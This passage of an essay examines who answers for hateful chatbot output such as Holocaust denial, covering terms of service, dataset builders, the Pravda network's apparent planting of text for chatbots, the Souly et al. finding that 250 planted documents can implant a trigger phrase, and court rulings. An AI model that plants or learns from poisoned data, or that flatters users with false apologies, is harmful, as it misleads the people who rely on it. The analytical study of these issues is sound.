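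A warning might give the family less reason to complain about seeing an offensive sentence, but it doesn't make the child the cause of that sentence or give the child any way to prevent it. In the same terms, the company writes, "We take measures to limit undesirable training data and outputs," and only the company can take those measures with Grok's training data.

Other companies' terms are similar. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. All six made users solely responsible for the output, but none explained how a user could meet that responsibility, and none accepted any liability on the provider's part. All but Google's also explicitly banned jailbreaking and reverse engineering, so a user who tries to find out why a model produced something may break the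 terms. Pandit and colleagues observe that a user who gets a bad answer can only change the message and hope for a better one.

The opposite view can also be overstated. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* concludes from an earlier episode that, whatever values models may find in their training data, "ultimately they express what their creators tell them to". OpenAI's staff didn't tell GPT-2 to deny the Holocaust. But they had some control over what it learned, unlike the child, who had no control over what the chatbot learned. The case for making the user answer for the text fails when the user asked for nothing hateful.

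### What terms of service can settle

A company and a user can still agree by contract how to divide damages. Suppose a court orders a company to pay $100,000 to someone harmed by its chatbot's text, and the company claims the money back from the user under an indemnity in its terms of use. If the user has only $2,000, the company bears the other $98,000. The person harmed can collect the full award from the company whether or not the user pays, because they never agreed to those terms.

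A person harmed by a model's output may never have used the service. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes a proposed class action by four people over sexual images made with Grok. xAI wanted to move the case from California to Texas, where X's terms direct users to sue. It argued that three plaintiffs had accepted those terms, partly by clicking "Got it" on a notice. Nobody alleges that the fourth plaintiff used X. She says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child. In late September, a federal judge in California refused to pause or transfer what appears to be the same case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

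Terms don't always bind users either. On August 13, 2026, another federal judge in California held that neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen had given a user clear enough notice to form a contract, PPC Land (2026) reports. The ruling came in a privacy case and decided only where that case would be heard. xAI takes a much stricter view of its terms, and is suing Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, in Texas for allegedly breaking them by suing the company in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

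Legislators can also hold the company responsible regardless of its terms. A Minnesota law does this for AI tools that undress people in pictures, though not for hateful text. It allows fines of up to $500,000 on the service provider, even though a user asks for the image, Gizmodo reports. xAI is challenging the law, but a federal judge has twice refused to block it while the case proceeds, most recently on September 4, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

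### Posting the text

A person who posts hateful text generated by a model is responsible for posting it, regardless of who else is responsible for producing it. They can read the text before they post it, so they can't say they had no way to foresee it, and they can easily choose not to post it. An adult who gets the false Auschwitz answer and posts it as fact has made a further choice beyond asking the question. How much blame they deserve depends on whether they meant to mislead people or were careless. Someone who posts a screenshot to expose the chatbot's mistake is reporting the denial without affirming it.

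The best argument for holding users responsible for hateful text is that most of the harm begins when someone passes it on. A paragraph of Holocaust denial in a private chat reaches only the person who asked for it. This argument holds even when the company was careless. Posting matters less for images of child abuse, because making one is already a serious wrong even if nobody shares it.

The case for holding the user responsible is weaker when the chatbot itself posts in public. KQED explains that users on X could tag Grok in a post asking it to edit an image, and the result would appear publicly in reply. Text replies raise the same problem, because the user chose to ask in public but couldn't read the answer before it was published. xAI has more to answer for in that first publication than a user who asked an innocent question, though anyone who then shares the reply answers for sharing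 it. The researcher who let a model post automatically on 4chan may not have read each message first either, but answers for them all because the automatic posting was deliberate.

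## The case that responsibility is shared, or that no one bears it in full

People write hateful pages, and others archive them and compile them into datasets, before a developer trains a model or a user types a question. On the shared view, each of these people answers for part of what the model produces. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody answers for all of it, because no one had enough control over what the model wrote.

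### The writer, the archive and the dataset

Someone who posts Holocaust denial on a forum wrongs the people it calls liars, and answers for that whether or not a model ever learns from the page. The poster's responsibility for what a chatbot generates ten years later is more doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident they could not have avoided by acting differently. A model trained on thousands of pages of denial would almost certainly have picked up the idea without this person's post. Someone posting in 2009 also couldn't have foreseen chatbots, and although someone posting today can, a single page still has no more influence over the result.

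A poster who regrets a page can delete it, though copies may survive. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), denies an accusation in The Atlantic that the archive lied to publishers about removals. Skrenta explains that the archive can't edit its files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks it to remove pages, Common Crawl leaves them out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. A developer who downloads the older files may therefore still get a page that its author took down years ago.

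Common Crawl has a fair excuse for keeping hate speech, since for most of its history its users were mainly researchers. According to Baack, it had one employee around the time OpenAI published GPT-3, which took more than 80% of its training tokens from the archive. The November 2025 crawl alone contains 2.29 billion pages (Common Crawl, *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025), and no small staff could judge them one by one. Common Crawl's director told Baack that anyone who wants to change what a model does should act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

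Common Crawl's staff fight spam, so leaving hate speech in the archive is a choice, and they know that developers now train models on it. Baack suggests that Common Crawl publish measurements of how toxic its crawls are, and perhaps change its terms to require anyone training a model on the data to disclose how they filtered it. That seems about right for a nonprofit with no control over the models. It owes developers a clear warning about the contents, which it can give without removing anything a researcher might need.

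Builders of public datasets have less of an excuse, because they select text specifically to train models. The research group EleutherAI made Pile-CC by scoring Common Crawl's pages on how closely they resembled pages that Reddit users had upvoted. It set the cut-off by how much text it needed, without considering how much hatred was tolerable. Baack adds that builders don't usually update their filters after publication, because they saw the dataset only as a step towards training a model, so faults that critics find later stay in. Other projects then adopt the same text by habit. BigScience, a research workshop that set out to build more open models, included a filtered version of Common Crawl partly because leaving it out would have spoiled comparisons with earlier models.

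A builder who learns that a filter lets denial through should warn the dataset's users and preferably release a corrected version. A developer is still responsible for training on the dataset without checking it. But blame could be distributed unfairly, because outsiders can find the faults in Pile-CC only because EleutherAI documented how it was made, while leading companies increasingly disclose nothing about their training data. If blame goes to whoever's mistakes are easiest to find, careful builders will publish less.

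### Text planted for models to learn

Unlike the forum poster, someone who plants text so that models will learn it foresees the output and wants it. That person therefore meets the conditions for blame as fully as a malicious user does.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. Its report, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, quotes the pro-Kremlin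 propagandist John Mark Dougan as saying that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence of his intentions, but weaker evidence of what the network's operators intend.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, and four of those used the link to support the falsehood. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that only Pravda had covered. They therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot has only bad ones to draw on. They also fault NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts and for mixing up answers that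 repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as false. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published similar doubts and described a quick test, which it calls anecdotal, where ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the stories NewsGuard had tested.

Alyukov and colleagues call their audit preliminary. They ran it in English on a single day in April 2025, on chatbots that are now well out of date. More importantly, neither audit examined a training corpus. These chatbots could search the web, so a link to a Pravda page shows that a search found the page but leaves open whether the model had learned anything from it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* suggests one possible route into training data, since Wikipedia's contributors have cited Pravda sites and developers train on Wikipedia. But nobody in these studies traced a false claim through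 Wikipedia into a model. The evidence that someone tried to influence chatbots is stronger than the evidence that they changed what any model learned.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that a few hundred planted documents can alter a model's behaviour. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

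Souly and colleagues planted documents that made a model write gibberish after a particular phrase. They didn't test whether planted pages could make a model deny the Holocaust in answer to ordinary questions, which may be much harder because the pages would have to compete with everything else in the corpus on the subject. Still, people who plant text can no longer say that a few hundred pages couldn't possibly have mattered. It is less clear how the result affects the developer's responsibility. The company now knows about the danger and should guard against it, but 250 documents in a pool the size of Olmo 3's would be about one in 39 million, and a careful company could easily miss them.

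Some propagandists fall between people who post for human readers and people who plant text for chatbots to pick up. Lawfare describes how other sites copied false stories from a group known as Storm-1516 so widely that the stories ended up in search results, and from there in chatbots' answers. Whoever wrote them may have had only human readers in mind. But they meant to deceive and wanted the stories to spread as far as possible, so people can reasonably blame them for the spread through chatbots too. Alyukov and colleagues say that data voids don't excuse developers, and the same applies here. A company can train its chatbot to tell the user when it has found only one poor source.

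### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for what computers do. Too many people contribute to a system, its makers treat errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it, as they now do in chatbots' terms of service. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with three co-authors, revisits these barriers.

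Nissenbaum called the first of these the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an accident, "it may not be obvious who is to blame", because the events closest to the harm often happen far from the decisions that led to it. With a chatbot's denial, the event closest to the harm is a user's question, but the decision that mattered most may be an engineer's choice of filter setting at another organisation three years earlier.

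Training makes responsibility harder to assign. If a car's brakes fail, an investigator can take out the part and find its maker. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares the contributions to an AI model to the ingredients of a blended soup, which nobody can separate by looking at the result. A data-science manager interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026) found it hard to tell whether an algorithm had learned a behaviour by itself or the organisation had intervened. An engineer in the same study voiced an excuse open to developers: "I am just using someone else's component." Similarly, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes interviews by Widder and Nafus in which engineers took responsibility only for the components under their direct control. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the outcome a "nobody's fault" environment.

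A small calculation shows what is wrong with the excuse. Suppose a chatbot would affirm Holocaust denial in 32 answers per million if nobody took any care, and each of five parties (the forum's owner, the archive, the dataset builder, the developer and the deployer) could halve that number. The figures are invented, and in reality the developer can do far more than the forum's owner. If $k$ of the five take care, the number of bad answers per million is

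$$N = \frac{32}{2^k}$$

The excuse that one's own part was small is weakest when everyone else makes it too. When all five parties take care, there is one bad answer per million. If only the dataset builder is careless, there are two, and the builder can say with some truth that the lapse made little difference. If all five reason this way, there are 32, and any one of them could have prevented 16 by taking care.

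When many people contribute to a model, it is hard to find out who was at fault, but that doesn't mean nobody was. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* calls tracing such harms an "addressable technical challenge". If the developer kept records of its filters and tests, someone can use them to check what it did.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, made the stronger claim that for some actions of learning machines no one is responsible, however good the records are. One example is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that they miss a costly meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and that no one could have predicted this delay.

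Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice.
2. The makers of a learning machine don't know exactly what it has learned and can't check it for errors.
3. The surroundings in which the machine works increasingly shape its behaviour, in place of a fixed program.
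4. To be useful, the machine must go on learning while it works, so it will make mistakes while it works.
5. People often can't supervise it, because it is too fast, has information they lack or would cost too much to watch.
6. Society can't do without such machines.

Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions for which nobody can justly bear responsibility, because nobody had enough control.

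Much of this describes language models well, although Matthias wrote long before them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies the argument to chatbots and observes that people can describe a model's tendencies but can't easily explain why it produced a particular token. The engineers, the product designers, the platform and the user can then each cite the system's complexity, since none of them controls a specific answer.

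The premise about learning during operation fits language models worst. A developer usually trains a model, stops, and releases the result, and the model's weights then stay the same until the developer changes them. The lift's manufacturer could not have tested the lift in the state that stranded the executive, because the lift reached that state by learning in use. OpenAI could have tested the exact version of GPT-2 that it released. A chatbot with live search can pick up a hateful post that appeared after the tests, and a company may train its next model on conversations with the current one, but in both cases the company set up the access to new text and can remove it.

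The claim that society can't do without the machines is also weak when applied to chatbots. Matthias had in mind uses such as space exploration and cancer diagnosis in places with no pathologist. A company that finds its chatbot denying the Holocaust can usually delay the release by a month without harming anyone.

Matthias anticipated the reply that makers can at least measure how often a machine goes wrong. He dismissed it in a footnote because a statistic about 97% of lifts doesn't guarantee that the machine won't make an error. That is true, but people can be at fault for running a risk as well as for causing a particular event, and negligence law depends on this. A company that can't predict which users will see denial can still choose whether to release a chatbot that it knows will produce some. Matthias partly conceded the point in another footnote, where he allowed that the manufacturer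 might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

### Replies to the gap

Some critics deny that there is any gap in responsibility. They argue that a machine has no right to act on its own account, so whoever puts it to work accepts responsibility in advance for what it does. On this view, someone is always responsible. But it would blame a company for an output that no amount of care could have prevented, which seems harsh. It is much easier to accept as a rule about who should pay. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds that no proposed solution to the moral side of the problem has won sufficient consensus.

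Another reply is that Matthias's argument works only for blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain itself to another, which can question, judge and perhaps punish it. The accountable party need not have caused the harm. People may choose it because it has the money or is best placed to explain. For instance, Parliament could require a chatbot's deployer to explain every serious incident of this kind to a regulator, even if no one had proved that anyone there was careless.

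A third approach divides responsibility according to each party's role. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would consider what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Someone who deliberately planted text ranks high on knowledge, while an ordinary forum poster contributed very little and ranks low on the other criteria. Common Crawl contributes a great deal of text but controls no model. The developer ranks high on all four criteria, so the shared view is closer to the case against the company than its name suggests.

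The same paper describes a case in which responsibility is harder to divide, because the risk comes from how two parties' work fits together. A dataset builder might keep pages of denial, clearly labelled, so that others can train software to recognise it. A developer's import program then drops the labels, and a chatbot learns the pages as ordinary text. The builder did nothing wrong, and the program worked as its author intended. Someone should have checked how the two fitted together, and only the developer could have, because it had both.

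Responsibility can be divided by role without the shares adding up to 100%. A court awarding $100,000 has to split a fixed sum, but blame has no fixed total. If a propagandist plants denial and a company ignores clear signs of it in testing, the company's carelessness doesn't make the propagandist any less guilty.

Part of the responsibility gap remains. If everyone took proper care and the chatbot still produces Holocaust denial once in a billion answers, perhaps nobody is to blame. Matthias compares such cases to a Mars rover lost in a sandstorm, where society blames no one and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. But Holocaust survivors have no such insurance against what chatbots say, so unless the company compensates them anyway, they bear the harm themselves.

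### Blame without credit

Matthias's argument assumes that a person must control an outcome to answer for it. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and co-authors point out in *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023) that blame ordinarily requires less. People can be blamed for carelessness even if they didn't intend the result, but they earn credit only through effort, talent or sacrifice. A user who publishes a chatbot's essay after a quick glance may therefore deserve little praise if the essay is good but full blame if it is hateful.

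Using a language model doesn't seem to reduce the blame people assign to someone who publishes harmful text. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about a character named Robin, who skims a blog post and puts it online. In some versions Robin had written the post, and in others a language model had. When the post was useful, participants gave Robin 12 to 25 points less credit on a 100-point scale for using a standard model, depending on the country. When it was full of harmful disinformation, using a model didn't significantly reduce the blame in the United States, the United Kingdom or China. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using one. The researchers couldn't make this comparison in Singapore because a programming error forced them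 to discard the versions without a model.

The survey dates from 2023, and it measures what people think rather than what is fair. Participants judged only Robin and could not blame the company that made the model, so the results don't show that blaming a user reduces the blame people give the developer.

### Blaming the model

More than a third of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment put some of the fault on the AI itself. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) concludes, as Porter and colleagues do, that a model can't bear moral responsibility, though people can still judge its output by moral standards. Nissenbaum made a similar point about computers by comparing them to a bullet, which helps cause a death but intends nothing. People who blame the computer may stop looking for whoever is responsible for the harm.

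There might still be practical reasons to treat a model as answerable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses AI agents with no human operator, such as a program that trades stocks from bank accounts it controls itself. Responsibility for these agents could become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". If such a program did damage and nobody could find its owner, holding the program liable could at least let victims collect from its accounts. Commercial chatbots don't raise this difficulty, because people know which company runs them. Making the chatbot liable would mostly help the company, which could put a small sum in the chatbot's name and keep the rest of its money out of victims' reach.

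Users sometimes ask a chatbot to apologise, and it usually will. A person who apologises admits a wrong, regrets it and promises not to do it again. The chatbot generates words to that effect the same way it generated the denial. *Irresponsible Counselors* lists two features of language models that make those words worth less. One is sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user, which can lead a chatbot to apologise for a correct answer if the user complains. The other is statelessness, meaning the model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Some products store notes about a user between chats, but these don't change the model for anyone else, so the next person to ask may get the same denial.

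An apology from the model can still do some good if it states clearly that the Holocaust happened and that the earlier answer was false. But it is poor evidence of what went wrong, because the model has no log of its training to consult and can produce a plausible explanation when asked. The company has records and can investigate, change the model or the system prompt, and compensate people, so its apology can include commitments it is able to keep.

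## Whose words are they? How courts have ruled

A company can apologise for its chatbot's Holocaust denial without conceding that the denial was its own statement, and in court that distinction can decide who pays damages. If generated text is the company's own statement, a claimant can sue over it much as they would sue a newspaper over an article. If the company is passing on other people's information, it looks more like a search engine or a forum, which have a good deal of legal protection in both the United States and Europe.

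Most of the relevant rulings date from 2025 and 2026, and most came early in a case, before anyone had tested the evidence. They concern false claims about fraud, public funding and sexual assault. None concerns hatred of a group, so applying them to Holocaust denial takes some extra argument.

### Section 230 and generated text

In the United States the dispute starts with Section 230, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, points to the statute's definition of such a provider, which covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Because partial responsibility is enough, two parties can both be providers of the same sentence, and a service that helped to create it can't escape liability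 by pointing to the other party's role.

Courts worked out what counts as helping to create illegal content long before chatbots. Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, made its users answer discriminatory questions, and a federal appeals court held that the site had contributed to the illegal content of the resulting profiles. The site kept its Section 230 protection for an open "Additional Comments" box because it hadn't told anyone what to write there. In another case, the same court protected a service whose recommendations and notifications merely helped users find one another's posts. Villanueva thinks the best comparison for a chatbot is a third case, in which a company allegedly introduced errors when it processed public records that came from other people. Section 230 didn't block the claims against that company.

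Jess Miers argues for protecting AI companies in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). Miers begins with how the technology works, citing the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's description of ChatGPT as a program that tries to "continue text in a reasonable way" based on the pages it has learned from. The model produces nothing until a user types a query, and its output depends on that query. On this argument, other people supply all the input, because strangers on the web wrote the corpus and the user wrote the prompt.

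The law professor Eugene Volokh took the opposite view the same year in "Large Libel Models?". According to the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, Volokh argues that all human speech rearranges words and patterns the speaker has met before, and that nobody thinks this excuses a person who arranges them into a libel. The Daily Journal article adds that the "remix" defence should fail whenever the claimant can prove the falsehood did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it.

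Volokh seems to have the stronger argument. Miers's is most persuasive when a user pastes in a paragraph and asks for a tidier version, since the user has then supplied nearly all of the content. It is much less persuasive for GPT-2's completion of "The Holocaust is", where the user supplied only a subject and a verb and the model generated the false claim.

Someone might still defend the company under Section 230 by arguing that the chatbot itself is the other "information content provider" and that the company only passes on its speech. Reason, the libertarian magazine, notes that this could leave nobody liable, and quotes Volokh's warning that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". In an ordinary Section 230 case, the claimant can at least sue the user who wrote the post, but a chatbot has no money and no legal existence.

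In a footnote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh concedes that a program may still be immune if it accurately restates or summarises material from its training data, even in different words. Drawing on work by another law professor, Derek Bambauer, Volokh distinguishes a program that produces "new semantic content" from one that repackages what already exists. This concession matters more for hateful text than for libel, because an invented criminal record is new content, while a model that sets out the usual arguments it has absorbed from Holocaust deniers might count as repackaging.

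### Writing an advertisement and spreading one

A court first gave one of these theories a serious hearing in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about penny stocks. The plaintiffs had fallen for a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters talk up a stock and then sell their own shares to the people who believed them. The promoters advertised on Facebook and Instagram and, according to the complaint, used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates text and images around an advertiser's message.

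On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the central passage. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have come up with the wording without inspiration from the scammers, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". This is close to a direct answer to Miers, because it means a company can be one of the output's creators even when the prompt was necessary to produce it.

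The same day, Seeborg reached the opposite result in a second, nearly identical case. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudulent ads, but did not allege that Meta had helped to write them. Seeborg dismissed their case because the scammers alone had decided what the ads would say. Together, the rulings distinguish writing content from spreading it. If they are right, X could claim protection when it shows people a user's post denying the Holocaust, but would have a much weaker claim when Grok, its corporate group's own chatbot, writes the denial in a reply. Villanueva makes a similar distinction for Grok's answers on X, but notes that the company can still call Grok a neutral tool when it only restates a question or brings up someone else's reporting.

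On June 11 Seeborg dismissed the investors' case in *Bouck* too, on grounds unrelated to Section 230. A federal statute stops plaintiffs from using state law to bring certain claims about false statements in the sale of securities. If Meta had helped write the false statements, as the investors needed to argue in March, then theirs was that kind of claim. In July a second judge dismissed two related suits for the same reason. Eric Goldman's blog describes this as a familiar pattern, in which the argument that gets a plaintiff past Section 230 later causes the plaintiff to lose.

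Nobody has yet won damages on this reasoning, which comes from one trial judge who was taking the investors' allegations as true. Other judges may follow it but don't have to. According to the blog, Section 230 may not cover new material that a model generates, as opposed to material that it copies word for word from a user or an index.

Meta also argued that no human had seen how suspicious the ads looked, because software had screened them. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to hand the job to software. His remark should worry companies whose defence is that nobody there knew. Goldman's blog complains, fairly, that the remark skips over the question of when a machine's owner knows what the machine has processed. That question also arises in defamation cases, where the defendant's knowledge can decide the outcome.

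### Walters and Starbuck

In May 2025, a Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a suit over a false statement that ChatGPT produced about Walters. A later Delaware opinion, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), describes the court's reasons. After both sides had gathered evidence, the Georgia judge concluded that a reasonable reader in the recipient's position could not have believed the statement. ChatGPT had shown warnings that it might be wrong, and the circumstances in which the reader received the answer gave further reason to doubt it. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. It wasn't enough that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool and knew that it sometimes made things up.

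Those reasons concern the reader's belief and the company's state of mind, and leave open whether the sentence was OpenAI's own. They would also be of limited help to a company sued over hateful text, because it mattered that this particular reader had good grounds for doubt. Someone who already half believes a conspiracy theory may believe a chatbot that confirms it.

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, got further with his defamation suit against Google in July 2026. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's chatbots produced between August and October 2025. They accused him of rape, of stalking a former wife who doesn't exist, and of taking part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. An earlier Google chatbot had offered arguments for executing Starbuck and had linked him to what the complaint calls a "notorious white supremacist". Claims Journal's *Google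 Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) identifies that person as Richard Spencer. Google doesn't contend that the 22 statements are true.

Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, and on July 24 Adams refused. Google had argued that Starbuck hadn't shown who received the statements, hadn't shown the required state of mind, and hadn't properly described any damage. It did not argue that the words belonged to someone else. For the purposes of its motion, Google assumed that AI output "can be defamatory", and Adams expressed no view on that. The ruling therefore did not decide whether a chatbot's words are its maker's.

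Delaware also sets a low standard for plaintiffs at this stage: Adams had to decide only whether success was possible, while federal courts require something closer to plausibility. This explains the oddest part of the opinion, which is that Adams let Starbuck rely, for now, on the chatbot's own statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck couldn't call the chatbot a habitual liar and then trust it on these points, but Adams reasoned that the chatbot might conceivably be able to inspect its own design. The statements are very poor evidence, for the same reason that a chatbot's apology is, and Google's logs will be much better evidence if Starbuck obtains them.

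Starbuck's better evidence is that he complained to Google. As a public figure, he has to prove that the defendant knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. When the defendant is an organisation, he has to prove this of the particular people responsible for the publication. That rule is hard to apply to a chatbot, because no employee reads an answer before the user does. But Starbuck had written to Google publicly in 2023 and 2024, and its legal department received two notices from him, on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 outputs came afterwards. If the people responsible read those notices and did nothing, they can no longer claim that they were unaware of the problem.

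The same reasoning could reach a company whose chatbot keeps repeating a particular hateful falsehood about someone after an accurate complaint. Adams left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later, since Starbuck's complaint hadn't mentioned them and Google hadn't put the text before the court. (Starbuck had sued Meta earlier over its chatbot's claims about January 6, but he dropped that case, so it produced no ruling.)

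### Free speech as a defence

A company that can't use Section 230 may turn to the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) argues that a company's choices about training data, fine-tuning and guardrails are "themselves expressive speech decisions". Courts protect newspaper editors when they exercise this kind of judgment in selecting letters for publication. Another argument is that readers have their own interest in receiving information, whether or not the thing that generated it has any rights.

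The first of these arguments fits badly with Section 230. A company claiming immunity under the statute says that the information came from somebody else, but to claim First Amendment protection for its choices, it has to say that the output expresses its own judgment. American lawyers may plead inconsistent defences in the alternative, but a judge will notice the conflict. The investors in *Bouck* had a similar problem as plaintiffs.

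Judges have been slow to settle whose words a language model produces. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit brought by the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech at all, and left the question open for a fuller record.

Even if generated text is speech, the First Amendment does not protect defamation. It does require a public figure such as Starbuck to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, so his burden of proof already accounts for the free-speech interest. The free-speech defence is much stronger for hateful text that names nobody, because the company can object that the government may not punish an opinion for being vile. It will ask why Holocaust denial should be unlawful when a model generates it if a person may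 lawfully print it in a pamphlet.

### Munich and Hamburg

German judges have answered the question of authorship more directly. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* (fraud scheme), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. An "AI Overview", a summary that Google's model generates from web pages, appeared above the ordinary results. According to the overview, which began with a yes, the shop had a reputation for disreputable practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name. The model had apparently confused the publisher with other companies, since the first source it linked to was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

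The publisher and one of its subsidiaries applied for an injunction. On May 28, 2026, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of what they asked for and threatened Google with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law distinguishes people who cause a violation directly from those who only contribute to one. It has long put search engines in the second group, so they need to act only once someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich judges put Google in the first group, whose members can be ordered to stop even if the court doesn't find them at fault.

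The judges had several reasons. The overview used its own words and structure, from the opening "yes" to a closing list of advice for victims. Most importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with any influence over its algorithms. Courts had been lenient towards search engines because nobody could use the internet without them, but people can easily use it without an AI summary above the links.

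Google replied that users could see the links, knew that the overview drew on other people's pages, and could check it. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that a newspaper answers for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that a summary wouldn't be of much use if nobody could trust it without opening every link.

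The court was also concerned that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a falsehood that took some investigation to disprove would have nobody to sue either. The judges left open whether Google's duty to check arises only after a complaint, since the publisher had complained twice, by email and then through Google's form. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary from a German law firm, suggests that a duty to verify after notice could matter more to search companies than the question of whose words they are.

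The ruling is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes the company's position that the case is about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. Google can also cite a Berlin decision from June 1, four days after the Munich one. Grünecker reports that the Berlin court saw AI summaries as presenting other websites' information, found that users understand them that way, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial communication. That case was about trademarks and unfair competition, where the legal test is different, so both rulings may stand.

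In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees the German courts converging on Munich's position and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The list omits Berlin, which makes the courts seem more united than they are. An appeal in the Hamm case may soon let Germany's Federal Court of Justice settle at least part of the matter.

The Hamburg ruling is the shortest of these and in some ways the most useful for hateful text, because the chatbot posts in public. On August 6, 2025, Grok answered a German user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, and Grok claimed that a high share of its income came from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any government money, directly or indirectly. On September 23, Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025).

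The judges addressed authorship in two sentences, writing that xAI runs the Grok account and, by presenting the statement there, had at least adopted it as its own. They also rejected the idea that readers discount a post because a machine produced it. Because Grok presents its answers as based on facts, the judges expected people to give them extra weight. This too was a preliminary order, made without a hearing. xAI had the burden of showing that the claim was true but offered nothing on that point, although it had a chance to respond. Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Campact v. XAI*, stresses that the judges simply applied the existing rules for false statements in the press. If xAI had mounted a stronger defense, the court might have discussed authorship at greater length and possibly reached a different conclusion.

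### Applying the rulings to learned text

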